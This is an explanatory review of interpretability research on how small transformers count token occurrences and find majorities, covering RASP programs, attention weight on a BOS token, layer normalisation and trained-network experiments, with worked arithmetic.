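# How trained transformers count tokens and find the majority: circuits, extracted programs and causal tests

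## What are counting and majority tasks, and what counts as an explanation?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, or single letters or digits in small experiments) and returns a score for each possible answer. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the right answers score highest. Nobody writes down a procedure for the network to follow, so researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to recover the procedure from the trained weights.

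Counting tasks are among the simplest test cases for explaining how transformers work. Researchers train a small transformer to report how often each token occurs in a sequence, or which token occurs most, and then try to work out how it does so. A line of ordinary code computes the right answer, and researchers can list plausible algorithms before they examine the network, which nobody has done for translation or conversation. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) describes two such algorithms. Relation-based counting compares the tokens with one another and adds up the matches. Inventory-based counting mixes all the tokens together, then uses a stored copy of the alphabet to read off one token's share. Both give the same output on every input, so researchers cannot tell from correct outputs which one a network uses.

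### The tasks

Four tasks recur in this literature. The string 0 1 1 0 1 can illustrate all of them because it has only two symbols and 1 appears more often than 0.

| Task | What the model must output | Output for 0 1 1 0 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | At each position, how many times that position's token occurs in the whole sequence | 2 3 3 2 3 |
| Most-frequent | The one token that occurs most often | 1 |
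| Binary majority | The same, with an alphabet of only 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Frequency ranking | Each distinct token once, commonest first | 1 0 |

Ranking tokens by frequency needs a rule for ties. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) uses the string a b b c, whose histogram is 1 2 2 1 and whose ranking is b a c. The letters a and c both occur once, and a ranks ahead of c because it comes first in the input. For binary majority, experimenters can leave ties out of the data.

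The tasks also differ in how much they require a model to compute. A model with exact counts could solve any of them, but binary majority needs only the sign of the difference between two counts, so a network could get it right without representing either count. Ranking needs the counts, an ordering of them and some way to avoid listing a token twice.

Papers use these task names differently. In Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, "Majority" means finding the most frequent symbol when the alphabet has more than two, and the two-symbol version is "Binary Majority". A later paper from an overlapping team, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, renames the larger-alphabet task "Most Frequent", although its appendices still use "Majority", in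 one place for the binary version. In the papers that use the label "Most-freq", it means frequency ranking, which is a different task from "Most Frequent".

"Counting" has a second meaning. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) uses it for reciting numbers in order. Given 2 and 5, the model must write 2 3 4 5 and stop. The model can do this without a tally by reading its own last output, stopping if it equals the end point, and otherwise writing the next number. Huang and colleagues extracted a program from a transformer trained on this task. The core of the program was a table that maps each number token to its successor, with attention handling the start and the stop. Such a table doesn't help a model find how many times a token occurs, so good results on recitation are no evidence about the histogram task. Below, "counting" always means tallying.

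### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first turns each token into an embedding, a learned vector of numbers. Most models add a second vector that encodes the token's position. Behrens and colleagues leave out the position vector because shuffling a sequence doesn't change any token's count.

From then on, the network keeps one vector at each position, called the residual stream. Every later component takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it. The components are arranged in layers, and each layer normally has an attention stage followed by a feed-forward stage.

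Attention is the only stage that moves information between positions. A layer has one or more attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score between position i and position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key. A function called softmax then converts the scores in a row into positive weights:

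weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum over all m of exp(score(i, m))

The head's output at position i is the average of the values under these weights. Because the weights in a row sum to one, a head by itself can compute shares and averages but not totals. In some transformers, every position can use values from every other position. In causal transformers, which are used for language models, a position can use values only from itself and earlier positions, so the model can give a majority answer only once the sequence has ended.

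The feed-forward layer applies the same function to each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero (or does something similar) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It can turn a share into another quantity, but it cannot use the vectors at other positions.

Before a component uses the vector, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned constants. The division makes it harder to analyse components separately, because each one's contribution then depends on the size of all the others. Simplified accounts of the architecture often omit layer normalisation.

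A final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score per possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. The possible answers are tokens in the most-frequent task and usually the labels "1", "2", "3" and so on in the histogram task. Because the network can only choose among the labels it has, it can represent a count accurately inside and still have no label for it.

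### RASP and the hand-written histogram program

Algorithms are hard to think about at the level of matrices, so Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, proposed RASP, a small programming language in which every operation has a counterpart in the transformer architecture. A RASP program handles whole sequences at once and has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat a step as often as the input might require.

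Elementwise operations change each entry of a sequence separately, as a feed-forward layer does. The operation `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison such as "equals". It returns a table of true and false values, with a row for each query position showing which key positions satisfy the comparison. This table corresponds to the attention pattern. The operation `aggregate` takes such a table and a sequence of numbers and, for each row, averages the numbers at the marked positions. If every row marks all five positions of 0 1 1 0 1, and the numbers are 1 wherever the token is 1 and 0 elsewhere, `aggregate` returns 3/5, the share of 1s, at every position. For counts, RASP has `selector_width`, which returns the number of marked positions in each row.

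With these pieces the histogram program takes two lines:

```
same_tok = select(tokens, tokens, ==);
hist = selector_width(same_tok, assume_bos=True);
```

The first line compares every token with every other and marks the equal pairs. In 0 1 1 0 1, the row for each 1 has three marks and the row for each 0 has two. The second line counts the marks in each row. This is purely relation-based counting, because the program stores no list of the alphabet and would run unchanged on new symbols.

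The `selector_width` in the second line is itself built from `select` and `aggregate`, and `aggregate` can only average. To get a count from an average, Weiss and colleagues use a BOS token, a special token placed at the start of every sequence, here at position 0. For a position that holds a 1, the steps are as follows.

1. `light0 = indicator(indices == 0)` makes a sequence that is 1 at the BOS position and 0 everywhere else.
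2. `or0 = sel or select_eq(indices, 0)` adds the BOS position to the marks in every row. The row now has four marks: BOS and the three 1s.
3. `or0_0_frac = aggregate(or0, light0)` averages the sequence from step 1 over the marked positions. One value out of four is 1, so the result is 1/4.
4. `or0_width = 1/or0_0_frac` inverts this and gives 4.
5. `bos_res = or0_width - 1` takes BOS off again and leaves 3, the correct count.

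For a position that holds a 0, the same steps give 1/3, then 3, then 2. The more matches a token has, the smaller BOS's share, and the program computes the count from that share.

If there is no BOS token, position 0 holds an ordinary token, and subtracting it from the count may be a mistake. The program corrects for this in two more lines. `and0 = sel and select_eq(indices, 0)` keeps the mark at position 0 only where the original comparison put one there, and `and0_width = aggregate(and0, light0, 0)` turns the result into a 1 or a 0, which the program adds back. In the string 0 1 1 0 1, with no BOS token, each 0 matches positions 0 and 3. Position 0's share is 1/2, and its inverse is 2. Subtracting 1 leaves 1, and the correction adds 1 to restore the count to 2.

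A RASP program can also be used to estimate how many layers and heads a transformer needs to run it. Each `aggregate` requires an attention head, and any operation that uses a head's result must come after that head. The histogram program needs one layer, with one head if there is a BOS token and two if there isn't. Frequency ranking needs three layers with up to two heads each. The program counts the tokens, moves repeated tokens to the back, and sorts the rest by count.

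### Four different claims

The claim that transformers count by comparing tokens can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

It may mean that some setting of a transformer's weights *could* compute the task this way. A RASP program is an argument for that, but it isn't quite a finished network, because Weiss and colleagues place few limits on elementwise operations and don't specify how a feed-forward layer would compute a step like 1/x. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, closed much of this gap with a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Neither RASP nor Tracr involves training, so the result concerns the architecture and doesn't establish what a trained model does.

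Another claim is that training *finds* a solution. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the sizes their programs predicted, on random sequences of up to 100 tokens. On the histogram task with BOS, the best of four models reached 100% test accuracy with a single head. Without BOS, two-head models averaged 99.9% and one-head models 91.9%, which fits the program's estimate. On frequency ranking, the best model of the predicted size reached 95.99%. Accuracy rose to 99.9% when they also trained a model to reproduce the attention patterns of the hand-written program. That model trained for 250 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 100, so the extra guidance may not account for the whole improvement. Still, a good solution existed at that size, and ordinary training had not found it. Friedman and colleagues report the same pattern for transformers constrained to be convertible into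 Python code. For many of their tasks, they could write a perfect program by hand, but training did not find one.

Another claim is that *this particular model uses this mechanism*, which high accuracy cannot establish. For example, the RASP program for sorting by Weiss and colleagues needs two layers, but transformers with only one layer sorted just as well, averaging 99.0% accuracy, and 99.9% with twice as many heads. Their attention was spread almost evenly over the input, so they probably counted each token in the limited alphabet and wrote the tokens out in order, which is not how the program sorts. On the histogram task with BOS, the trained head's attention pattern closely resembled the hand-written one. That resemblance is a reason to suspect a mechanism, but it does not show that the model's output depends on that mechanism.

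*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the model's internal steps. According to their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a valid mechanistic explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace a chain of causes from one step to the next, and make predictions that could fail. The claim "the weight on BOS carries the count" meets these requirements. If it is true, changing only that weight should change the reported number. Researchers test such predictions by disabling a component (ablation) or by copying an internal value from one run into another (activation patching).

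Zhou and colleagues conjecture that transformers tend to stay correct on inputs longer than those they trained on when a short RASP program solves the task. They explicitly present this as a rule for predicting behaviour and do not claim that trained weights resemble the compiled program. Huang and colleagues later looked for such programs inside trained models, using D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that ordinary transformers can be translated into.

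The last claim is that the mechanism is *correct on all inputs*. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained a histogram model that scored 100% on its sampled test set. Given seven copies of the token 4, it output six at every position. The input's length and symbols were allowed in training, and the extracted code showed that the attention step had counted seven correctly. The model had no label for seven because seven had never been an answer in the training data.

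For small tasks, a computer can settle this last question up to a fixed length by trying every possible sequence. With six symbols and lengths from one to seven, there are 335,922 of them. Each extra position multiplies the number of sequences of the maximum length by six, so this method soon becomes impractical, and it can never cover every length. Claims about sequences beyond the checked range need an argument about the mechanism.

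The example of the seven 4s also shows that an explanation of a model can be accurate when the model itself is wrong. The network answers "six", so a faithful explanation has to predict "six", even though the correct count is seven. Researchers who extract a program from a trained model therefore usually report both how often the model gives the right answer and how often the program gives the same answer as the model, including when the model is wrong.

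## How can attention, which averages, produce a count?

An attention head outputs a weighted average, and the average of ten copies of a vector is the same as the average of two. Suppose a head splits all its weight equally among the tokens that match the one at its own position. If there are c matches, each gets weight 1/c, and the weights sum to 1 for every c. The head attends to the right tokens, but its output doesn't depend on how many there are.

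*Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (Ouellette, Pfister and Jud, 2023) reports this obstacle in a version of the histogram task on coloured grids. For each coloured cell, a one-layer transformer had to report how many cells shared its colour. The standard model, trained on grids of up to 6 by 6 cells, reached only 32% accuracy even at that size. Removing softmax and layer normalisation raised accuracy to 100%, and it stayed there on grids of up to 100 by 100. In a 3 by 3 example, the modified model gave every cell of the matching colour a weight of about 0.23, whether there was one such cell or three, so the total weight grew in proportion to the count.

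They concluded that standard transformers cannot learn to count in a way that generalises. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the modified model differed in its feed-forward layer, which was simpler, as well as in softmax and normalisation. The input also contained only grid cells, with no extra token for attention to use as a reference.

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general argument. If a sequence is written twice in a row, every count doubles but every average stays the same. A layer that only averages and has no information about position therefore gives the same output for both versions. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for transformers with neither position codes nor a causal mask. The argument doesn't apply when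 the input has a BOS token, because that token appears only once even when the rest of the sequence is doubled.

### The weight on BOS

The hand-written histogram program of Weiss and colleagues computes a count from BOS's share of the marked positions. Softmax attention can do nearly the same. Suppose a sequence has n tokens after BOS, and the head is at a position whose token occurs c times. It gives one score to BOS and to each of the c matching tokens, and a score lower by T to the other n − c tokens. The softmax formula then gives:

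weight on BOS = 1 / (1 + c + (n − c) · exp(−T))

When T is large, the last term is close to zero, so the weight is about 1/(1 + c). If the value vector of BOS points in a direction that no other token uses, the head's output has a component of about that size in that direction, and later parts of the model can read it.

| Count c | Weight on BOS, 1/(1 + c) | Gap to the next count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
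| 2 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.143 | 0.018 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.008 |

The gap between the weights for counts c and c + 1 is 1/((1 + c)(2 + c)), which shrinks roughly with the square of the count. It is 0.05 between 3 and 4, about 0.009 between 9 and 10, and about 0.0001 between 100 and 101. An error of 0.01 in the weight would not change a count of 3, but it could turn a 9 into a 10.

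These figures hold only if the non-matching tokens get no weight. With T = 1 and ten tokens, the weights for counts of 3 and 4 are 0.152 and 0.139, so the gap falls from 0.05 to 0.013. The weights also change with sequence length, because longer sequences have more non-matching tokens. Yehudai and colleagues point out that T has to grow with the logarithm of n to keep the total weight of these tokens small.

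A token other than BOS can also serve as the reference. In their own construction, the model counts how many times, c, the last token appears in the sequence, and a position code tags the last position. The tagged token always matches itself, so it gets weight 1/c, and the tag reaches the output scaled by 1/c.

### From a weight back to an integer

If x is the attention weight on BOS, the count is 1/x − 1. A feed-forward layer can only approximate this division, because it computes a function made of straight pieces and each hidden neuron can add only one bend. The curve 1/x is steepest near zero, where the values of x for high counts lie close together. Yehudai and colleagues prove that such a layer needs a number of neurons proportional to n to approximate the curve well enough to distinguish all counts up to n.

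A network that chooses among the labels "1", "2", "3" and so on can avoid the division. Behrens and colleagues show that a single hidden neuron is enough, because each label's logit can be a different straight-line function of that neuron's value. One suitable set of lines, in which t_k = 1/(1 + k) is the weight expected for count k, is:

logit for label k = 2 · t_k · x − t_k²

This equals x² − (x − t_k)², so the label whose expected weight is closest to x scores highest. For a count of 3, x is 0.25. Label 3 scores 0.0625, label 4 scores 0.0600 and label 2 scores 0.0556. The margin over label 4 is 0.0025, the square of the 0.05 gap between their expected weights in the table. Between 9 and 10 the margin is only about 0.00008. The network needs few hidden neurons, but it has to store a separate line for every count it can output.

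### When frequencies are enough

If a head gives all tokens equal weight, its output contains each token's share of the sequence. A model can turn this share into a count only if it also has the sequence length. In the main experiments of Behrens and colleagues, every sequence had ten tokens, so a share of 0.3 always meant a count of 3. This is why inventory-based counting could work there even with uniform attention.

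Finding the most frequent token, or the majority in a binary string, doesn't require the input length n, because dividing every count by n doesn't change which is largest. A head can average over the whole input, and the rest of the network only has to compare each token's share. So although averaging destroys counts, that is no reason to expect a transformer to fail at finding the majority.

For tasks that need counts, the BOS token can supply the length. Under uniform attention over BOS and n other tokens, BOS gets weight 1/(n + 1) and a token that occurs c times gets c/(n + 1) in total, so dividing the second weight by the first gives c. Position codes can also supply the length, but Barbero and colleagues argue that they make the task harder to learn, because the model then has to learn from the data that order doesn't matter.

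### Contextual counting

In *Contextual Counting*, Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024) looked for these mechanisms in trained models. Each input was a 512-token sequence of 0s and 1s, with square brackets marking off four regions, and the model had to report the number of 1s in each region. An encoder processed the sequence, and a decoder received the four region labels and used attention to collect information from the encoder. Each had one layer with one head. For most of the analysis, the researchers left the feed-forward layer out of the decoder so that they could add up each token's contribution to the answer.

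The best model had a BOS token, causal attention and no position codes. In its encoder, each 1 attended only to the brackets before it. The share of those brackets that are opening ones is 1 in the first region, 2/3 in the second, 3/5 in the third and 4/7 in the fourth. Between regions it is always 1/2. The encoder used this share, which attention can compute easily, to label each 1 with its region.

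In the decoder, attention for a given region went to the 1s in that region and to BOS. For n such 1s, the logits were:

n · a(1) · v(1) + a(BOS) · v(BOS)

Here a is an attention weight and v is a token's contribution to the logits of all possible answers. One of the two contributions rises across the possible answers and the other falls, and their sum peaks near n. Without BOS, attention would go only to the 1s, and the output would be the same for any n. The formula closely matched the model's output. It also reproduced a flaw in the model, which spread its probability over more neighbouring answers as n grew.

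Models that used a different reference provide further evidence. One model trained without BOS attended to the closing brackets instead. Every training sequence had four of them, so they worked as a constant. The model still worked on sequences of 300 tokens but failed when there were only three regions. Another model used the 0s, which make up half the sequence on average. It worked with three regions but failed on shorter sequences. The explanation predicts both failures, because the size of the reference changed in each case. But Golkar and colleagues changed the inputs rather than the attention weights, and changing the inputs can affect other parts of a model too.

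Non-causal models performed very poorly. Without a causal mask, every 1 can attend to the same brackets, so averaging over them cannot identify which region a 1 is in. The difficulty is in locating the regions, not in counting, so this result doesn't suggest that the ordinary histogram task needs a causal mask.

Among causal models, those without position codes reached the highest accuracy, close to 100%, but training often failed to find a good solution. Models with rotary codes, which mark position by rotating vectors, found good solutions more often. The best rotary model relied on the slowest-rotating components, so it barely used position. Models with learned absolute position codes did worse. Their attention favoured particular positions even though the task has no special positions, which is the kind of difficulty Barbero and colleagues describe. ALiBi, which reduces attention to distant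 tokens, worked better when the reduction was weaker. Each configuration had only three training runs, so the ranking is rough.

### What layer normalisation does to a count

Layer normalisation rescales a vector to a fixed length, so it removes any count encoded in that length. In the grid experiment, Ouellette and colleagues put normalisation back into the attention part of their softmax-free model. Accuracy was still 99.97% on 6 by 6 grids, but fell to 81% at 10 by 10 and 46% at 12 by 12.

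A vector can also carry a count in its direction. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, study this in a very small model. The input contains n spaces and some letters, up to L in total, followed by one boundary token that plays the role of BOS. The model has a single attention head and no feed-forward layer, residual connection or position codes. It multiplies the head's output by a read-out vector to get one number, which they round to the nearest integer. They work out how large the norms (lengths) of the model's trained vectors must be for the rounded answer to be right on every input up to length L.

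Without softmax, every space adds the same vector to the output, so the outputs for successive counts are evenly spaced along a straight line. A fixed read-out vector recovers the count exactly at any length.

With softmax, the output for an input of n spaces lies on the segment between the boundary token's vector and the space's vector. Its position along the segment is n/(n + γ), where γ is the attention weight on the boundary token relative to one space. With γ = 1 this is n/(n + 1), which is one minus the BOS weight in the table above, so the steps shrink as n grows. A linear read-out needs nearly equal steps, so γ must be very large, which keeps the outputs near the start of the segment. The model must then magnify the tiny steps. For L = 100, a γ of 20,000 is enough, since an input of 100 spaces gives 99.5025, which rounds to 100. In general, γ must grow with L², and the steps must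 be magnified by a factor of about L². The read-out vector and the space's vector can share the magnification, so each needs a norm that grows in proportion to L.

Normalisation after attention turns the count into an angle. Let A be the boundary token's contribution and C the contribution of one space, both after normalisation has subtracted the mean. The softmax denominator scales the whole vector, but normalisation's rescaling cancels this, leaving only the direction of A + nC, where n is the number of spaces. If A and C are perpendicular and equally long, the angle between this direction and A is 71.6 degrees for three spaces, 76.0 for four, 83.7 for nine and 84.3 for ten. Without a boundary token, A would be zero and nC would point the same way for every n, so normalisation would erase the count.

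The angles bunch together at high counts, but less than the softmax steps do. If the spaces' total contribution is a tenth of the boundary token's, softmax divides by a number 10% larger than it would with no spaces. Normalisation divides by a number only 0.5% larger, because the lengths of perpendicular vectors combine through their squares. The counts therefore need less magnification, about L^(3/2) instead of L². If normalisation has no learned scale, the read-out vector has to supply all the magnification. If it has one, the scale and the read-out vector share the magnification, and each needs a norm of only about L^(3/4).

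Normalisation before attention, by contrast, limits the attention scores because it fixes the length of the token vectors. As a result, γ cannot exceed e^(2√d), where d is the number of entries in each vector, and the model cannot count in sequences beyond a certain length, however large its read-out vector is.

| Attention and normalisation | How the output carries the count | Norm needed to count to L |
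|---|---|---|
| No softmax, no normalisation | Equal steps along a line | Independent of L |
| Softmax, no normalisation | Shrinking steps along a segment | Grows as L |
| Softmax, normalised after attention, no learned scale | Angle | Grows as L^(3/2) |
| Softmax, normalised after attention, learned scale | Angle | Grows as L^(3/4) |
| Softmax, normalised before attention, no learned scale | Shrinking steps along a segment | Impossible beyond a length of order e^√d |
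| Softmax, normalised before attention, learned scale | Shrinking steps along a segment | Grows as L |

The limit in the fifth row has little bearing on ordinary transformers, because this model uses fixed query and key matrices, and Shaffy and colleagues show that learned ones remove the limit. All of these requirements also assume that the model must output the count as a single number. If it has one label per count instead, the norms can stay bounded in every row, because the model only has to tell neighbouring counts apart. However, the margin by which the correct label wins then shrinks as L grows, and the model must store a vector for each label.

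They trained both kinds of read-out with normalisation after attention and no learned scale, using vectors of 16 entries. For L = 1,000 they checked all 501,501 combinations of spaces and letters. The single-number model was never off by more than 0.0056, and its 1,001 possible counts lay within an arc of 0.0002 radians. In the label model, the counts covered 1.7 radians. Only one of the label model's three training runs got every input right, with a smallest margin of about one millionth. The other two reached 99.99% and 99.8%.

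In another experiment, they capped the norms and measured how far each single-number model could count. Without normalisation, the range grew in proportion to the cap, as predicted. With normalisation after attention and no learned scale, it grew as the cap to the power 0.68, close to the predicted 2/3. The model with a learned scale counted at least ten times as far as either of the others once the cap was 100 or more, but its fitted exponent was 1.00 instead of the predicted 4/3. At the highest caps, it fell short of lengths that hand-built weights are guaranteed to reach, so the optimiser probably limited its range.

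Training by ordinary gradient descent was harder. With L = 250, the softmax model without normalisation reached an average test accuracy of about 99% after 20 million steps, but only one of six runs gave outputs that rounded correctly on every input. The norms grew early in training, while γ lagged behind.

Shaffy and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models fail on inputs longer than those they trained on. Training can stop once the norms are large enough for the training lengths, but longer inputs may need larger norms. They present this as a hypothesis because the mathematics covers only a single attention layer.

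They also looked for crowding in Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer language model, using 14,400 prompts that asked how often a letter occurred in a list of 256 items. At the last layer, the internal vectors for neighbouring counts between 91 and 100 were less than half as far apart as those for counts between 1 and 10. A linear read-out trained on the output of the first layer recovered 77% of the low counts exactly and 62% of the high ones. The crowding resembles that in the small model, but the mechanism can't simply be the same, because every list had the same length. For inputs of a fixed length, the small softmax model gives equally spaced counts when spaces and letters get equal scores.

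## What do small transformers learn when trained to count every token?

A transformer with a BOS token can count by comparing tokens, and one that always receives sequences of the same length can count from each token's share of the sequence. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained nearly 6,000 small networks on the histogram task to find out which designs lead to which strategy. Their study, *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, is the first version of the paper that named relation-based and inventory-based counting.

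Every sequence had L = 10 tokens from an alphabet of T = 32 symbols. (T no longer means the gap between attention scores, as it did above.) Each network had a single transformer layer. It mixed the tokens' d-dimensional embeddings, added each position's own embedding to its mixture through a residual connection, and passed the result through a feed-forward layer with p hidden neurons. The mixing stage averaged or summed the embeddings instead of separate value vectors. The networks had no position codes, causal mask or layer normalisation.

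Behrens and colleagues compared three kinds of mixing: dot-product attention, dot-product attention with a BOS token, and "linear mixing", a learned table of weights that stays the same regardless of the tokens. They trained each kind with and without softmax. They tried 14 values from 1 to 128 for both d and p, with five training runs per combination. Each run lasted 500 epochs of 10,000 new sequences, and the test set had 3,000 more.

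The researchers sampled each sequence by first dividing its ten positions into groups of various sizes and then assigning a symbol to each group. If they had drawn each token uniformly from 32 symbols, about 75% of positions would have had a count of 1, and the networks would rarely have seen high counts.

With embeddings of at least 32 dimensions, three of the six designs counted almost perfectly with very few hidden neurons, and in principle they need only one. These were the two designs with a BOS token and the one with dot-product attention without softmax. The other three needed about 32 hidden neurons, one for each symbol.

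### Relation-based counting

To explain this split, Behrens and colleagues chose weights by hand that solve the task. When d is at least T, the symbol vectors can all be perpendicular and have length 1, so each has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with any other. They set the BOS vector to the sum of all the symbol vectors, so its dot product is 1 with every symbol vector and T with itself. Without softmax, the network computes the count of a token x that occurs c times as follows.

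1. Attention compares x with everything in the sequence. BOS scores 1, each of the c copies of x scores 1, and all other tokens score 0.
2. These scores serve directly as weights, so the mixture is BOS + c · x.
3. The residual connection adds x once more, which gives BOS + (c + 1) · x.
4. The hidden neuron takes the dot product of this vector with the BOS vector. BOS contributes T and each x contributes 1, so the result is T + c + 1.

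With 32 symbols, the neuron's value is 36 for a count of 3 and 37 for a count of 4, whichever symbol x is. The output layer then picks the label using the straight lines described above, one per label. The feed-forward layer needs only one neuron because attention has already compared the tokens.

With softmax, the neuron's value becomes 2 + (T − 1) · w, where w is the weight on BOS. If attention is sharp enough for w to be close to 1/(1 + c), the value is about 9.75 for a count of c = 3 and 8.2 for c = 4. The values are unevenly spaced, but one neuron is still enough. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) reports that GPT-2 small, a language model, also has heads that count against a BOS token, some of them in the first layer.

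Without softmax, the network doesn't need a BOS token. It can add the same extra vector to every symbol's embedding and use that shared direction as the counter. If the extra vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the symbol vectors, matching tokens score 2 and non-matching tokens score 1. If c of the ten tokens match, the mixture plus the residual has a component of 1 + 2c + (10 − c), or 11 + c, in the shared direction. Weiss and colleagues had predicted that a one-layer, one-head transformer would need a BOS token for this task. This construction is an exception, although it omits the softmax that their transformers used.

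### Inventory-based counting

Linear mixing cannot compare tokens because its weights are the same for every input, so the feed-forward layer has to compare them. In the construction by Behrens and colleagues, each position in a sequence of L tokens gives weight 2a to itself and a to every other position, where a = 1/(L + 1), or 1/11 for ten tokens.

After the residual connection, the vector at a position with token x contains x with a coefficient of 1 + a + c · a. Any other symbol has a coefficient of k · a, where k is the number of times it occurs, and this is always below 1. The hidden layer has one neuron per symbol. Each neuron takes the dot product of the position's vector with its symbol's vector, subtracts 1 + a, and outputs zero if the result is negative.

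Suppose the symbol x occurs three times and y occurs seven times. At a position with x, the neuron for x receives 15/11, subtracts 12/11 and outputs 3/11. The neuron for y receives 7/11, and subtracting 12/11 makes this negative, so it outputs zero. Multiplying the x neuron's output by 11 gives 3, the count of x.

The mixture contains the counts of all the symbols, and the residual connection marks which count to report. This requires at least one neuron per symbol (p ≥ T), because the count of a symbol without a neuron could not reach the output.

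### Why softmax attention without BOS needs an inventory

Dot-product attention can compare tokens, but adding softmax prevents relation-based counting because attention then only averages. All symbols play the same role in the task, so the counting direction must be the same for all of them. If every token has the same component in that direction, the average has it too, whatever the sequence. A BOS token avoids this problem because it differs from the tokens being counted.

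The count does survive elsewhere. If each matching token gets r times the weight of a non-matching one, the total weight on the copies of x is:

r · c / (r · c + L − c)

For r = 3 and ten tokens, the total attention weight on tokens matching x is 0.56 for a count of 3 and 0.67 for a count of 4. If r were very large, the total would be close to 1 for every count, so attention mustn't be too selective. This weight appears along x's own vector, which is a different direction for each symbol. The feed-forward layer therefore needs a neuron for each symbol, even though attention has already separated matching tokens from non-matching ones.

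The argument assumes that the network treats all symbols the same way. Training doesn't guarantee this, but the results from trained networks are consistent with the argument. Networks with dot-product attention, softmax and no BOS token came close to 100% accuracy only with about 32 or more hidden neurons.

### More symbols than dimensions

The constructions so far need an embedding entry for every symbol, whereas language models have far more tokens in their vocabulary than entries in their embeddings. When d is smaller than T, the symbol vectors can't all be perpendicular. A result called the Welch bound gives a minimum for the largest overlap (dot product) between any two of them:

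largest overlap ≥ √((T − d) / (d · (T − 1)))

For 32 symbols, the minimum is 0.03 with 31 entries, 0.18 with 16 and 0.31 with 8. These overlaps add noise because non-matching tokens no longer score exactly zero and a neuron for one symbol also responds slightly to others.

A network can tolerate some of this noise because counts are whole numbers. The output layer can still tell a count of 3 from a count of 4 if the neuron's possible values for each fall in separate ranges. For linear mixing, Behrens and colleagues' formula amounts to requiring a largest overlap of at most 1/(2L − 3), which is 0.059 for ten tokens. Putting this into the Welch bound gives d ≥ 28.9, so the embedding needs 29 entries. Relation-based counting without softmax needs 30.

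Dot-product attention with a full inventory does much better because its noise depends on the square of the overlap. The overlap determines both the attention weight of a non-matching token and how strongly the neuron then responds to it, and both are small. An overlap of up to 0.24 is acceptable.

Softmax removes most of the noise before it reaches the feed-forward layer. Suppose each symbol scores 1 with itself and at most 0.7 with any other. If the network multiplies all scores by 30, a non-matching token gets at most about 0.0001 of a matching token's weight. The vectors then only have to be distinct, not nearly perpendicular, and the required number of entries grows with the logarithm of the alphabet:

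d ≥ ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉ + 2

The brackets mean rounding up. For 32 symbols, log₂ 33 is 5.04, which rounds up to 6, so d must be at least 8.

| Mixing | Strategy | Hidden neurons | Smallest d for T = 32, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with or without softmax | Inventory-based | 32 | 29 |
| Dot-product, no softmax, with or without BOS | Relation-based | 1 | 30 |
| Dot-product, no softmax, with or without BOS | Inventory-based | 32 | 12 (8 in the 2025 version) |
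| Dot-product with softmax and BOS | Relation-based | 1 | 8 |
| Dot-product with softmax, no BOS | Inventory-based | 32 | 8 |

The published 2025 version has a tighter bound in the third row, which comes to 7.2 and rounds up to 8. Its text gives 7 for both this bound and the softmax bound, but the formulas give 8.

Behrens and colleagues found that the trained networks started to succeed at sizes close to these limits. The limits based on the Welch bound are best cases, because sets of vectors that reach the bound exist only for some combinations of T and d. The softmax limit isn't the lowest possible, since two entries would be enough in theory. But the network would then need more and more numerical precision as T and L grew, and the researchers think training is unlikely to find such a solution.

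Small embeddings also reduce the overall size of a network. With d = 32 and ten labels, the feed-forward layer has 53 parameters if p is 1 and 1,386 if p is 32. But dot-product attention adds 2,048 parameters at d = 32, compared with 100 for linear mixing, and this increase is larger than the saving from a smaller p. In the experiments, the designs capable of relation-based counting still reached high accuracy with the fewest parameters, probably because some of them also work with much smaller embeddings.

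### What the trained networks contained

To find out which method individual networks used, Behrens and colleagues looked at the attention weights. They also fed the feed-forward layer artificial mixtures of embeddings and checked which embeddings in the mixture changed the predicted count.

For relation-based counting, the researchers examined their best network with two hidden neurons, which used softmax, a BOS token and 45-entry embeddings and reached 99.9% accuracy. Its attention weight on BOS took a different value for each count. They then gave the feed-forward layer a mixture of one symbol from the residual connection, a second symbol, and a varying amount of BOS. The predicted count changed with the share of BOS. At the BOS weights measured in the attention matrix, the prediction was right for every count, whichever symbols they used.

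However, the attention pattern was the reverse of the one in the construction. Matching tokens got less weight than non-matching ones, so the weight on BOS rose with the count instead of falling. In the extreme case, matching tokens would get no weight and every other token would get as much as BOS, so the weight on BOS would be 1/(1 + L − c). For L = 10, this is 0.125 for a count of 3 and 0.143 for a count of 4.

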